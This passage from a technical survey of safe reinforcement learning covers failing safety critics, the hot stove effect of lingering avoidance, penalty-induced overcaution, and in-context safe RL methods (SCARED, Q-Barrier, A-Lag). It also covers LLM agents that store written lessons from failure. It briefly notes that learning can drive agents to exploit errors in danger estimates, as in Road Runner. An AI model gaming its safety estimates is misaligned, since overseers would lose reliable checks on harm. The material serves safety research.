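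"Zero violation" therefore still allows individual episodes with a cost of 100. Li and colleagues also cover limits on single steps, but these too apply to the expected cost. For an accident that must never happen, the limit would have to be zero, and then no policy could be strictly below it.

### Where the safeguards fail

These methods all rely on an estimate of danger, and learning can steer the agent towards that estimate's mistakes, as happened in Road Runner and can happen with learned cost models. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk also favours underestimates, like those Gao and colleagues found in cost critics, and the error grows with the number of actions compared. Suppose 100 actions all have a true risk of 0.1, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the 100 estimates will then be about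 0.025 on average. Training a critic to overestimate risk, or adding an uncertainty penalty, counteracts this, but a group of networks can all give the same wrong estimate if they learned from the same incomplete data.

The fallback may also be unsafe. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that, in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't escape it. They suggest the system could call a human supervisor at that point, which would help only if the warning came early enough for a person to act. Recovery policies that planned with a learned model did much better on the block tasks than those without one, possibly because planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

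Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method for assuming that the agent can make an emergency stop in any state. A wheeled robot in a corridor more or less can, but a car on a motorway or a robot in mid-stride can't. A fallback that is safe from the starting position may fail from states reached during exploration, so SOOPER re-estimates the prior policy's future cost at every step.

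Some measures of safety can hide serious failures. Recovery RL scored agents by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of violations plus one. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does one with 999 successes and 99 violations, although the second has caused eleven times as much harm. Averages over training can also hide long runs of violations. If an agent with a budget of 25 has a cost of 10 in 900 episodes and 150 in the other 100, its average of 24 is within the budget. Those 100 episodes might be scattered through training or consecutive. If they were consecutive, they would suggest that the agent had not responded to its violations at all, and on a real robot they could mean 100 accidents before anyone intervened. Researchers would need to report the worst episode and the longest run of violations, as well as the average and the total, to reveal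 such failures.

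## When avoidance outlasts its reason

An agent can also keep avoiding an action after the danger has passed, or after an accident that was only bad luck. This mistake is hard to correct because the agent stops collecting the data that would reveal it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. An agent that overrates an action corrects its mistake sooner, because it keeps choosing the action and sees the results. Forgetting also begins when an agent stops collecting data about an action, but it leads the agent to stop avoiding a real danger.

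### Abandoning a good option by chance

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0 and a risky option that pays +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. The risky option pays 0.4 per trial on average, so the agent should always take it. The agent starts with the risky option, tracks that option's average payoff, and switches permanently to the sure 0 if the average falls below 0.

The average is below 0 exactly when the total is. The total goes up or down by 2 on each trial, which makes it a random walk, and the agent quits when the total first reaches −2. Let h be the probability that this ever happens. With probability 0.4, the agent loses the first trial and quits at once. With probability 0.6 it wins, and the total must then fall from 2 to 0 and later from 0 to −2 before the agent quits. Each of those falls is the original problem over again, so each has probability h:

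h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The total tends to rise, so some agents never quit, which rules out 1. Two-thirds of agents therefore abandon the better option, and three-fifths of those do so after a single trial.

With the probabilities swapped, the risky option loses an average of 0.4 per trial. Every agent quits, after five trials on average. Even an agent that wins its first trial needs only about ten more to learn that the option is bad.

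If the agent counts losses double, a win adds 2 and a loss subtracts 4. The total then falls by 0.4 per trial on average, so the agent is certain to abandon the original, better option. This agent is right to quit by its own measure, but the agent that counts wins and losses equally is wrong to do so.

### Looking risk-averse without a risk-averse objective

The agents that count wins and losses equally compare only average payoffs, and their objective gives bad outcomes no extra weight. Yet most of them would keep the risky option only if it won more than two-thirds of the time, for an average payoff above 0.67. Someone who watched them end up with the sure 0 would probably conclude, wrongly, that they dislike risk.

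A better rule for when to stop testing an option would reduce unwarranted avoidance but not eliminate it. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that a risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same average and a symmetric distribution, even if it follows an optimal learning policy. Testing the uncertain option means forgoing the sure payoff, so even an optimal learner sometimes stops before it knows the uncertain option's true average.

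According to the same work, the bias can reverse when the uncertain option has rare, large losses. Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 with 99 per cent probability and −99 with 1 per cent probability, for an average of 0. After trying it 50 times, about 60 per cent of agents have never seen the loss and value the option at +1. The hot stove effect therefore makes agents avoid options with frequent, moderate setbacks, but gives little protection against the rare disasters that worry safety researchers most.

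People show similar patterns. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, reports that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. That fits the theory, but such an experience might also change a manager's willingness to take risks.

### Sampling less is enough

The agent in the example stops trying the risky option altogether. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even when a bad impression only makes the agent try an option less often.

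In his example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is not. It then averages all the payoffs it has seen. If the first two average +1, the ten new payoffs bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new payoff brings it up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the final average is too low overall, with an expected value of −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with an estimate below the true value of 0.

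The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so the learner underestimates noisier options more. Denrell proves that the expected average is too low for any distribution of payoffs, provided that a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. If the learner instead takes more samples after a bad first impression, the bias is positive.

The result also holds for a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, if its starting estimate is correct. The delivery robot uses this update after each run. An ε-greedy robot still takes the ramp occasionally after a fall, but less often than before, so random exploration weakens the bias without removing it. For simple averages, the bias disappears as samples accumulate.

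A Bayesian learner, which accounts for how little evidence it has, does better. Its beliefs are correct on average across all the options it might face. Yet when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, most such learners still end up with a belief below the prior average, and a minority with larger errors in the other direction balances them.

### Heavy penalties early in training

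A penalty for harm makes the first bad experiences much worse, and a neural network can spread their effect to states where nothing bad has happened. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* shows this in Island Navigation, a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Entering the water brings a negative reward and ends the episode. Each episode used one of four versions of the island, chosen at random, so that the agent couldn't just memorise a route.

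An ordinary DQN explored at first, but after some early penalties it gave low Q-values to every state, safe or not. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. It avoided the water but did not reach the goal consistently. A second DQN also received the distance to the nearest water as part of its state. It learned low values for squares beside the water and high values for squares farther away, and it found the best policy. Both agents received the same penalty, but the first failed because it could not distinguish dangerous states from safe ones.

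*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar trap in a method that plans with a learned model. In both environments tested, the highest penalty setting often prevented the agent from learning to earn reward.

A safeguard that blocks actions can have the same effect. If a safety critic rates a harmless action as dangerous, the agent never takes it, so it collects no data that could correct the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a safety filter may also turn many different proposals into one safe action, so that the agent seems to be exploring when it isn't. It recommends logging the difference between each proposed action and the one executed.

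### Learned safety representations

Real environments rarely supply the distance to danger, so the researchers replaced it with their model's prediction of how many steps each state is from an unsafe one. The model gives a probability distribution over this number up to a fixed horizon, including the chance that the agent stays safe throughout. The agent receives the prediction as part of its state. The prediction does not change the reward or block any action.

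The table shows the effect of adding this prediction to CPO, averaged over five seeds. Harm covers the whole of training.

| Task | Score: CPO | Score: with prediction | Harm: CPO | Harm: with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 failures | 4,797 failures |
| Driving in traffic | 9% success | 47% success | Total cost 2,715 | Total cost 1,997 |
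| Goal | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 per 100 steps |
| Button | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 per 100 steps |

Scores rose substantially on all four tasks. Harm fell by more than a quarter on two of them and by about 7 per cent on Goal and Button. The original agents may have been too cautious in safe places, which would explain these results, but the prediction may also have helped simply because it is a useful input. Results varied widely between seeds, especially in driving.

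Giving CPO a single predicted number for the current policy's risk did not help, probably because its cost critic already contains that information. A distribution learned only from the current policy helped somewhat, and one learned from a range of past policies helped most. A predictor trained on Button also sped up learning on Goal, even without further training.

The method misses distant dangers. A robot at the start of a long single-track road that ends at a cliff is already in danger, but the method predicts that it is safe because the cliff is many steps away. The prediction also doesn't distinguish between minor and serious harms.

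### How much evidence should change an agent's mind

We can judge whether an agent gives up too soon only if we know how much evidence should have been enough. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world where this is known exactly. An agent must get past obstacles such as a locked chest, with two tools for each. The usual tool for the chest, a key, normally works 80 per cent of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the other tool, a hammer, does, but a failed attempt looks the same as in a normal game.

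If the lock has changed in a fraction ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

With ν = 0.05, this is 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice if this figure is above about 44 per cent. The best policy is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

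The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a scripted player, which switched tools with the probability given by the formula. The models learned to do the same. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise.

| Situation | Chose the hammer before reinforcement learning | Chose the hammer after it | Better choice |
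|---|---|---|---|
| Lock changes in 5% of games, one failure | 22% | 10% | Key |
| Lock changes in 5% of games, two failures | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| Lock changes in 30% of games, one failure | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Reinforcement learning improved the models' choices about when to abandon a tool. They became less likely to abandon a reliable tool after one failure, the reverse of the hot stove effect, because a single failure had usually been bad luck across many games. They also became quicker to abandon a tool when the evidence justified it.

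### When the better action is too rare to learn

These results depended on the models already trying the hammer fairly often. In other sets of training games, the researchers replaced most of the scripted player's games with those of a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. Nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch when the hammer appeared in one in 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs did when it appeared in at most one in 232. Reinforcement learning even cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

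The explanation lies in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all attempts fail, or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from. A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If each attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts contains a success with probability

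1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Adding this up over all groups gives the expected number of successful groups in a run, which the researchers calculated before training. When that number was about 35, the agent had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was about 10% when the number was 10, and about 90% when it was 80.

This explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget of 102,400 attempts. With groups of 256, the budget covers only 400 problems. The lock has changed in about 20 of them, so a run can produce at most about 20 successful groups, however often the model tries the hammer. Only one of ten such runs learned to switch, compared with nine of ten for groups of 4 or 16. With eight showings of each of the same 400 problems, all ten runs learned to switch.

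A larger budget also helped the runs that had seemed hopeless. With the hammer in one of 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four to eight times the original budget, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of being learned. Splitting a budget into fresh starts made the results worse, because each restart discarded the progress made so far.

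In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine rules tested or for none. In one run, it never tried that tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on other obstacles can therefore undo an avoidance that the agent never tests directly, at least when the situations have the same structure.

The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training set-up. Lower learning rates raised it two- or threefold, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also examined OLMo-3-7B, a much larger model with ordinary pre-training. It was less likely to switch after one failure when it had a stronger prior for the usual tool, but it didn't play whole games reliably enough for them to test the figure.

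### Retesting, optimism and outside information

The most direct remedy is to retest avoided options on a schedule. In the example with payoffs of +2 and −2, the agent's total is always −2 when it quits. If it then tries the risky option on one trial in 20, regardless of the option's average so far, the total returns to 0 after five retests on average, or about 100 trials. The agent may quit again, but the total tends to rise, so it eventually stays with the better option. If the option actually loses an average of 0.4 per trial, retesting reduces the agent's average payoff by 0.02 per trial.

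Even a few extra samples help. In Denrell's example, taking five more samples instead of one after a bad start reduces the bias from −0.141 to −0.034. But results from the puzzle world suggest that very rare retests may not be enough for a neural network, because training on everything else can outweigh the occasional success.

An optimistic starting estimate makes the agent less likely to quit. Suppose the agent begins with an imaginary credit of 10. Its total must then fall by six steps instead of one, so it abandons the good option with probability (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent. But if the option is bad, the agent loses an average of 12 before quitting, instead of 2. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off for slower or less precise learning, which protects good options but also makes the agent persist with poor ones.

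Agents can also learn about an option without taking it. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* predicts that learners take more risks when they can see what reward the rejected option would have given. A robot could get that information from a simulator or from other robots that still use the ramp. But a simulator built only from the robot's own experience would provide little new information about a ramp the robot has stopped using, and robots that share one policy may all stop using the ramp at once.

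### When avoidance should last

Retesting is a poor idea when a single failure is irreversible. If each retest has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, 50 retests destroy it with a probability of about 39 per cent. Whether even one retest is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to lose the robot. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a ramp is broken and will wreck the robot on its next visit. Otherwise the ramp will save one unit on each of 500 remaining trips, and one visit is enough to find out which is true. The expected saving is 400 units, so the test is worthwhile only if losing the robot is equivalent to losing less than 2,000 units. If a person could be killed, avoiding a ramp that is probably fine may well be the right policy.

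*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes A-learning, an algorithm that makes avoidance permanent by design. It bans an action in a given situation after one harmful outcome and never lifts the ban. It also bans actions that lead to situations where every action is banned. In one example, one action always gives a reward of +1, while another gives +5 for 800 uses, then −10 for the next 800, and keeps alternating. Q-learning with a constant step size keeps changing its estimate each time the reward switches, while A-learning bans the second action at the first loss. A-learning never bans a set of actions that avoids harm forever.

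The drawback is that A-learning rules out an action even when the loss was bad luck. It would eventually abandon the option that gives either +2 or −2, since a loss is bound to happen. It would also eventually ban a robot's safest corridor if the robot fell there once in 1,000 trips. An earlier method, which Heger proposed in 1994, records the largest loss seen for each action and picks the action with the smallest. It gives rare losses just as much weight, but it can still choose the least bad option when none is perfectly safe.

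Another approach leaves the retesting to a more trustworthy mentor, which may be a person or a program. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from an earlier result that an agent can be sure of eventually learning the best policy in every possible environment only if it tries every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. The agent in the paper does not seek this guarantee. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a very large loss, so once it has learned to expect high rewards, it expects little gain from trying anything new and risks a large loss. It hands control to the mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times.

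Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its own policy never triggers a simple kind of unprecedented event before a mentor has. If the mentors are safe, the agent avoids such dangers permanently, but it can still learn that a feared action is harmless by watching a mentor take it. The agent may keep avoiding a useful action if no mentor ever tries it.

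The agent is a mathematical idealisation that no computer can run exactly. It would also need its mentors for a long time. The chance of a random handover to a mentor at step t is t^(−1/3), and each handover lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the mentors would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

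## Learning from past costs without retraining

A delivery robot that moves to a new building meets new hazards. If it can learn about them only by changing its network's weights, it needs many runs and training equipment on site, and it may lose what it learned elsewhere. In-context reinforcement learning avoids this by keeping the weights fixed and giving the network a record of the robot's earlier episodes as input, so the robot can avoid a route where it collided before.

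### How a network with fixed weights learns

An in-context policy reads the current state and a history of the states, actions, rewards and costs from earlier episodes on the same task and the current episode so far. The network is usually a transformer, the type of model behind large language models. If the robot hits a pillar in its first episode, the history in the second episode includes where the collision happened and its cost. A well-trained network then assigns lower probability to moves that lead there. Deleting the history returns the robot to its initial behaviour, which would end any avoidance that is no longer needed but also erase the robot's record of real dangers.

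The network first has to learn how to use a history, which requires training on many tasks. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers run an ordinary learning algorithm on each task and record its progress from the first episode to the last. They then train the network to predict each action in the record from everything before it. Later actions are better than earlier ones, so the network has to imitate the improvement as well as the final skill. In reinforcement pretraining, the network has no records to imitate. It plays many episodes of each task in a row with its history as input, and training maximises the total return, which favours networks that learn a new task quickly.

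One hypothesis is that the network learns to carry out something like a reinforcement-learning algorithm each time it processes the history. Theoretical work supports this for some network designs. A network could also do well by recognising which training task the new one resembles. Most earlier methods worked this way, according to Moeini and colleagues.

### A budget for every episode

The safe version of the problem adds a budget d for each episode:

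maximise E[G₁ + … + G_K] subject to E[C_k] ≤ d for every episode k

Here G_k and C_k are the return and total cost of episode k on a task the agent has never seen. The limit applies even to the first episode, when the history is empty. As in the two-door example, the agent can be sure of staying within the limit only if it has prior knowledge, which here has to come from the training tasks.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) uses a weaker condition, which requires only that the average cost over all K episodes stay within the budget. With a budget of 10, an agent could incur a cost of 55 in its first episode and 5 in each of the next nine and still meet the condition.

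Researchers have tested three methods for this problem, SCARED, Q-Barrier and A-Lag, on versions of the same five simulated environments:

| Environment | Hidden from the agent | What incurs a cost | What is new in the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (a grid) | Goal and obstacles | Stepping on an obstacle | Goals and obstacles mostly near the edge, not the centre |
| PointGoal and CarGoal (robots on a floor) | Goal and hazards, until the robot reaches them | Touching a hazard | The same change |
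| HalfCheetah and Ant (running robots) | A speed limit | Running faster than the limit | Speed limits not used in training |

In Moeini and colleagues' DarkRoom, a square four units farther from the centre is about seven times less likely to hold an obstacle in training, but about seven times more likely to hold one in testing. The agent therefore has to cope with layouts that were rare in training. The running tasks are easier because the speed limits in testing come from the same range as those in training.

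### SCARED: one multiplier for all episodes

SCARED, the method of Moeini and colleagues, uses reinforcement pretraining with a multiplier. A separate limit for each of K episodes would normally need K multipliers, but the designer would then have to fix the number of episodes in advance, and multipliers for later episodes might get fewer updates. An ordinary single multiplier would penalise costs even in episodes that are already within budget. SCARED has one multiplier but applies it only to the excess:

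G₁ + … + G_K − λ × [max(0, C₁ − d) + … + max(0, C_K − d)]

If the budget is 10 and three episodes cost 25, 12 and 6, the total excess is 15 + 2 = 17. The 4 units left over in the third episode do not reduce this total. After each round of training, λ changes in proportion to the excess of the worst episode, here 15, so it falls only when the worst episode is within budget.

This penalty would also solve a problem in the earlier two-route example, where no value of λ made the 40 per cent mixture better than all other policies. If only the excess counts, that mixture is the single best policy for every λ above 40. Taking the short route more often adds reward without penalty up to 40 per cent, and beyond that the added penalty exceeds the added reward.

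Moeini and colleagues prove a general version of this result under standard assumptions. If the updates no longer change the policy or λ, the policy is the best one within the budget. They do not prove that training reaches such a point. Their program also uses each episode's actual cost instead of the expected cost, which can make the agent much more cautious than the formula would. With a budget of 0.04 crashes per trip, a history of 50 trips with one crash would raise λ by 0.96 times the step size, while a history without crashes would lower it by only 0.04 times the step size. The agent would therefore be trained to crash far less often than the budget allows.

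After training, λ is no longer used. The agent's behaviour then depends on its state, its history and the remaining budget. The agent receives this budget as an input at every step, and it resets to d at the start of each episode.

In all five environments, SCARED's returns rose and its costs fell as the history grew. Larger budgets led to higher returns, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. Two methods that update their weights on each test task did not adjust to the budget in this way.

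SCARED also did better than Safe AD, a version of algorithm distillation that imitates the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian. Safe AD takes as inputs the return still wanted and the cost still allowed. It was competitive in DarkRoom, but on Ant its cost rose and its return fell from episode to episode. This comparison may understate what distillation can do, because outside DarkRoom, Moeini and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with a cost budget of zero throughout. Safe AD therefore had no examples there of how to use a larger budget.

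### Q-Barrier: checking each action against the remaining budget

A SCARED agent takes its remaining budget into account only in the way it learned during training, and it may still choose an action that is likely to exceed that budget. Kwon and colleagues added an explicit check, called Q-Barrier, to a SCARED policy. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It lists the candidate actions. In DarkRoom these are all the possible moves, and in the other environments they are eight actions drawn from the policy.
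2. Four cost critics use the history to predict the cost from each action to the end of the episode, and the program keeps the highest prediction.
3. It subtracts this prediction from the remaining budget. The result is the action's barrier value.
4. If the barrier value is zero or more, the action keeps its usual weight. If it is −x, the program multiplies the weight by e⁻ˣ.
5. It draws an action at random according to these weights.

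Suppose the remaining budget is 4 and the policy is equally likely to choose two moves, with predicted costs of 3 and 6. The second move has a barrier value of −2, so its weight is multiplied by 0.135 and its probability falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. In the experiments the check was looser, because the program first multiplied the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment. With a factor of 1.25 and the same cost units, the second move would have a probability of about 27 per cent.

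A stricter version removes every action with a negative barrier value. If no actions remain, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. It performed much like the softer version in most environments, but on HalfCheetah it had both higher costs and higher returns. Kwon and colleagues think errors in the learned model may have made the strict cut-off unreliable there.

The paper also proves a limit on how far the barrier value can fall in one step. The best barrier value available at the next step is at least the chosen action's current value, minus one term for the critics' error and another for the error in predicting the next state. This limit does not guarantee that an episode stays within budget, because both errors can accumulate and the soft version can still choose actions with negative values. In tests of a closely related condition, the critics' predictions were high enough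 to satisfy it on 70 to 90 per cent of steps, depending on the environment.

Averaged over the test episodes, Q-Barrier improved on SCARED in both return and cost in DarkRoom and Ant, but not on HalfCheetah:

| Environment | Return: SCARED | Return: Q-Barrier | Cost: SCARED | Cost: Q-Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

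Early on in PointGoal and CarGoal, Q-Barrier earned more reward than SCARED but also incurred more cost. Its cost was lower than SCARED's from the third episode in PointGoal and the second in CarGoal. Kwon and colleagues report cost reductions of 25 and 20 per cent from those episodes onwards. When they varied the budget and averaged over all episodes, the reductions were only 2 and 1 per cent. If the cost limit applied to every episode, the high-cost first episodes would matter most.

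### A-Lag: a multiplier that keeps learning after training

The third method, A-Lag, comes from *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a multiplier to Safe AD and keeps updating the multiplier after training, while the network's weights stay fixed.

The researchers also replaced PPO-Lagrangian with a teacher whose histories show how to search within a budget. In DarkRoom, the teacher tries a new move with a probability that falls from 100 to 10 per cent as its budget runs out, and otherwise waits. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost, and once it has found the goal it takes the shortest known safe path. On the running tasks, it speeds up in stages until it first incurs a cost. Safe AD earned higher returns in all five environments with histories that started with many different budgets than with histories that all started with the largest budget,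 but its costs clearly fell only in DarkRoom and HalfCheetah.

A-Lag adds an output to the network that predicts the immediate cost of each action, ĉ(a). If the distilled policy chooses action a with probability π(a), A-Lag chooses it with a probability proportional to

π(a) × exp(−λ ĉ(a))

The multiplier λ starts at zero on each new task. After an episode with total cost C and budget B, it changes to

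λ + η (C − B) / B_max, kept between 0 and λ_max

where B_max is the largest budget used in that environment. In DarkRoom, B_max is 15, and η and λ_max are both 1. If the budget is 5 and the first episode costs 8, λ rises from 0 to (8 − 5)/15 = 0.2.

Suppose that in the second episode the policy gives a 60 per cent probability to a move with a predicted cost of 2 (in the network's scaled units) and 40 per cent to a move with a predicted cost of 0. The first move's weight becomes 0.6 × e^(−0.4), or about 0.40, so its probability falls to about 50 per cent. If the second episode has a cost of 4, λ drops by 1/15 to about 0.13. λ can't exceed 1 even after many violations, and at 1 the first move would still have a probability of 17 per cent. The researchers chose each cap by testing fixed multipliers on training tasks and taking the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75 per cent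 of its return.

The multiplier λ also preserves some information about costs that are too old for the network to use. In DarkRoom, the network trained on sequences of 100 steps, a little more than three episodes, but a test lasts 50 episodes. An old collision can therefore drop out of the network's input, much as old failures drop out of a replay buffer, while λ can still reflect that the agent exceeded its cost limit.

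### What raising λ guarantees

For a fixed history, raising λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. The proof shows that the rate of change is

d E[ĉ] / dλ = −Var(ĉ)

where Var(ĉ) is the variance of predicted cost across the actions the policy might choose. A variance can't be negative, so the expected predicted cost can only fall or stay the same. In the example, it falls from 1.2 to about 1.0. If the network predicts the same cost for every action, the variance is zero and λ has no effect.

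This doesn't guarantee that actual costs fall. The prediction may be wrong, especially for actions the teacher rarely took, and it covers only the next step. A robot could avoid a bump with a cost of 1 by entering a passage where every way out has a cost of 5. Changing an action also changes the states and history that follow, so the condition of a fixed history no longer holds after the first change. Because λ changes only between episodes, it can't limit the cost of the first episode or stop a later one that is going badly.

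In the Ant experiment, the multiplier raised the network's mean cost from 3.54 at λ = 0 to 4.08. In PointGoal and CarGoal, larger fixed multipliers sometimes led to more violations.

### Results for A-Lag

The table compares A-Lag with Safe AD trained on the same teacher's histories. Figures are averages over three seeds, and final return is the average over the last three episodes. A violation is an episode that exceeds its budget.

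| Environment | Final return: Safe AD | Final return: A-Lag | Mean cost: Safe AD | Mean cost: A-Lag | Violations: Safe AD | Violations: A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
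| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final return in four. The cost differences in PointGoal and HalfCheetah are small enough that they could be due to the choice of test tasks. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded the budget more often than Safe AD, but by about 13 units each time rather than 20. On Ant, it exceeded the budget about half as often but by twice as much, so the average excess per episode was about the same.

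The multiplier doesn't explain all of these differences. At λ = 0, A-Lag's policy has the same training objective as Safe AD, yet its mean cost on Ant was already 3.54, compared with 5.55 for Safe AD. Chance variation between training runs probably caused that gap, and the multiplier then raised A-Lag's cost. The clearest evidence that the multiplier helps comes from CarGoal, where it reduced the mean cost from 14.28 to 11.80 and the violation rate from 20.1 to 16.4 per cent. It reduced the violation rate in all five environments, although only slightly in PointGoal.

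The results also depend on the teacher's skill. The researchers repeated the comparison with half as many histories and five mixtures of strong and weak teachers. A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in 16 of the 25 combinations of mixture and environment. But on Ant with only weak teachers, A-Lag's mean cost was 18.95, compared with 6.15 for Safe AD.

### From simulated tasks to real ones

These experiments are not enough to rank the three methods, because the A-Lag researchers did not test SCARED or Q-Barrier and the versions of the environments differ, for instance in the size of the DarkRoom grid. The four A-Lag researchers also worked on both other methods, so the three sets of results are not independent.

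All the tasks are small simulations that report an exact cost after every step. If a robot damaged something its sensors don't register, its history would include no cost for the damage, so A-Lag would treat the episode as low-cost and might lower λ. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a cost signal and a suitable budget, and that it does not remove the risk from hazards outside the model.

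The test tasks also contain the same kinds of hazard as the training tasks, in new places or at new speeds. A-Lag's network had trained on 309 dark rooms before its first DarkRoom test. The results therefore give little indication of how such an agent would handle a kind of harm that never occurred in training. Someone would also have to write a new search rule for A-Lag for each kind of task, because the teacher's rules for DarkRoom don't work for a running robot.

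Finally, every simulated agent can start another episode after a costly one. Learning from history can help a robot that scrapes a wall and keeps working, but not one that is destroyed in its first accident.

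## Written lessons from failure in language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model can record its errors in words. The model reads text about its task and acts by running commands, calling programs (tools) or clicking on web pages. After a failed run, it can write a lesson, a note about what went wrong, and read it before a later run. The model's weights stay fixed, as they do when an in-context policy reads a history of costs.

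A written lesson from a single failure can change the agent's behaviour, whereas a small update to a Q-value barely changes it. But the model can be wrong about why the run failed, and it may then repeat its mistaken advice to itself many times.

### From one run to the next

Suppose an agent exports a company's sales records every night and can use either of two tools. One night, the tool it chose returns an error. A typical system then works as follows:

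1. The program saves the run's trajectory, which is the sequence of the agent's observations, reasoning and actions.
2. A test, a person or another model marks the run as a success or a failure.
3. The model reads the trajectory and this outcome and writes a lesson, such as "if one tool returns an error, switch to the other".
4. The program stores the lesson in a memory outside the model.
5. Before the next run, the program searches the memory for lessons from similar tasks.
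6. It adds these lessons to the model's input, and the model chooses its first action.

The third step is especially prone to error. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, point out that a label of success or failure doesn't show which of a run's many actions caused the result. The model has to guess the cause and when its advice applies. Q-learning has the same difficulty, but it averages over many runs, while a written lesson may rest on only one.

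### Reflexion, ExpeL and ReasoningBank

Reflexion, an early method that Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the agent write a reflection on each failed trial and keep it for later trials. ExpeL, from the same year, draws general rules from successful and failed runs and keeps them in a list that the model can add to, edit or shorten.

ReasoningBank (2025) gives the model different instructions after successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to consider why the run failed and write at most three items, each with a title, a sentence on when to use it and up to three sentences of advice. The released version instructs the model to write "concrete, actionable recovery procedures". This wording implies that the agent should have acted differently, but a good decision can also fail by chance.

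### A learned value for each memory

ReasoningBank retrieves lessons from similar tasks whether or not they have helped before. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, add a learned value Q to each memory. When a new task arrives, the program first finds memories from sufficiently similar tasks. It then ranks them by

score = (1 − w) × similarity + w × Q

after rescaling similarity and Q so that they are comparable. The designer chooses w, which is between 0 and 1. The highest-ranked memories go into the model's input. After the run, the program moves the value of each one part of the way towards the run's reward, using the delivery robot's Monte Carlo rule for memories instead of actions.

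Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the tasks and the model's behaviour don't change, the value settles around the true average reward. Its variance is then at most η / (2 − η) times the variance of the reward, where η is the step size. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a memory that leads to success half the time has a value with a standard deviation of up to 0.11 at η = 0.1. The program therefore can't reliably distinguish that memory from one that leads to success 55 per cent of the time.

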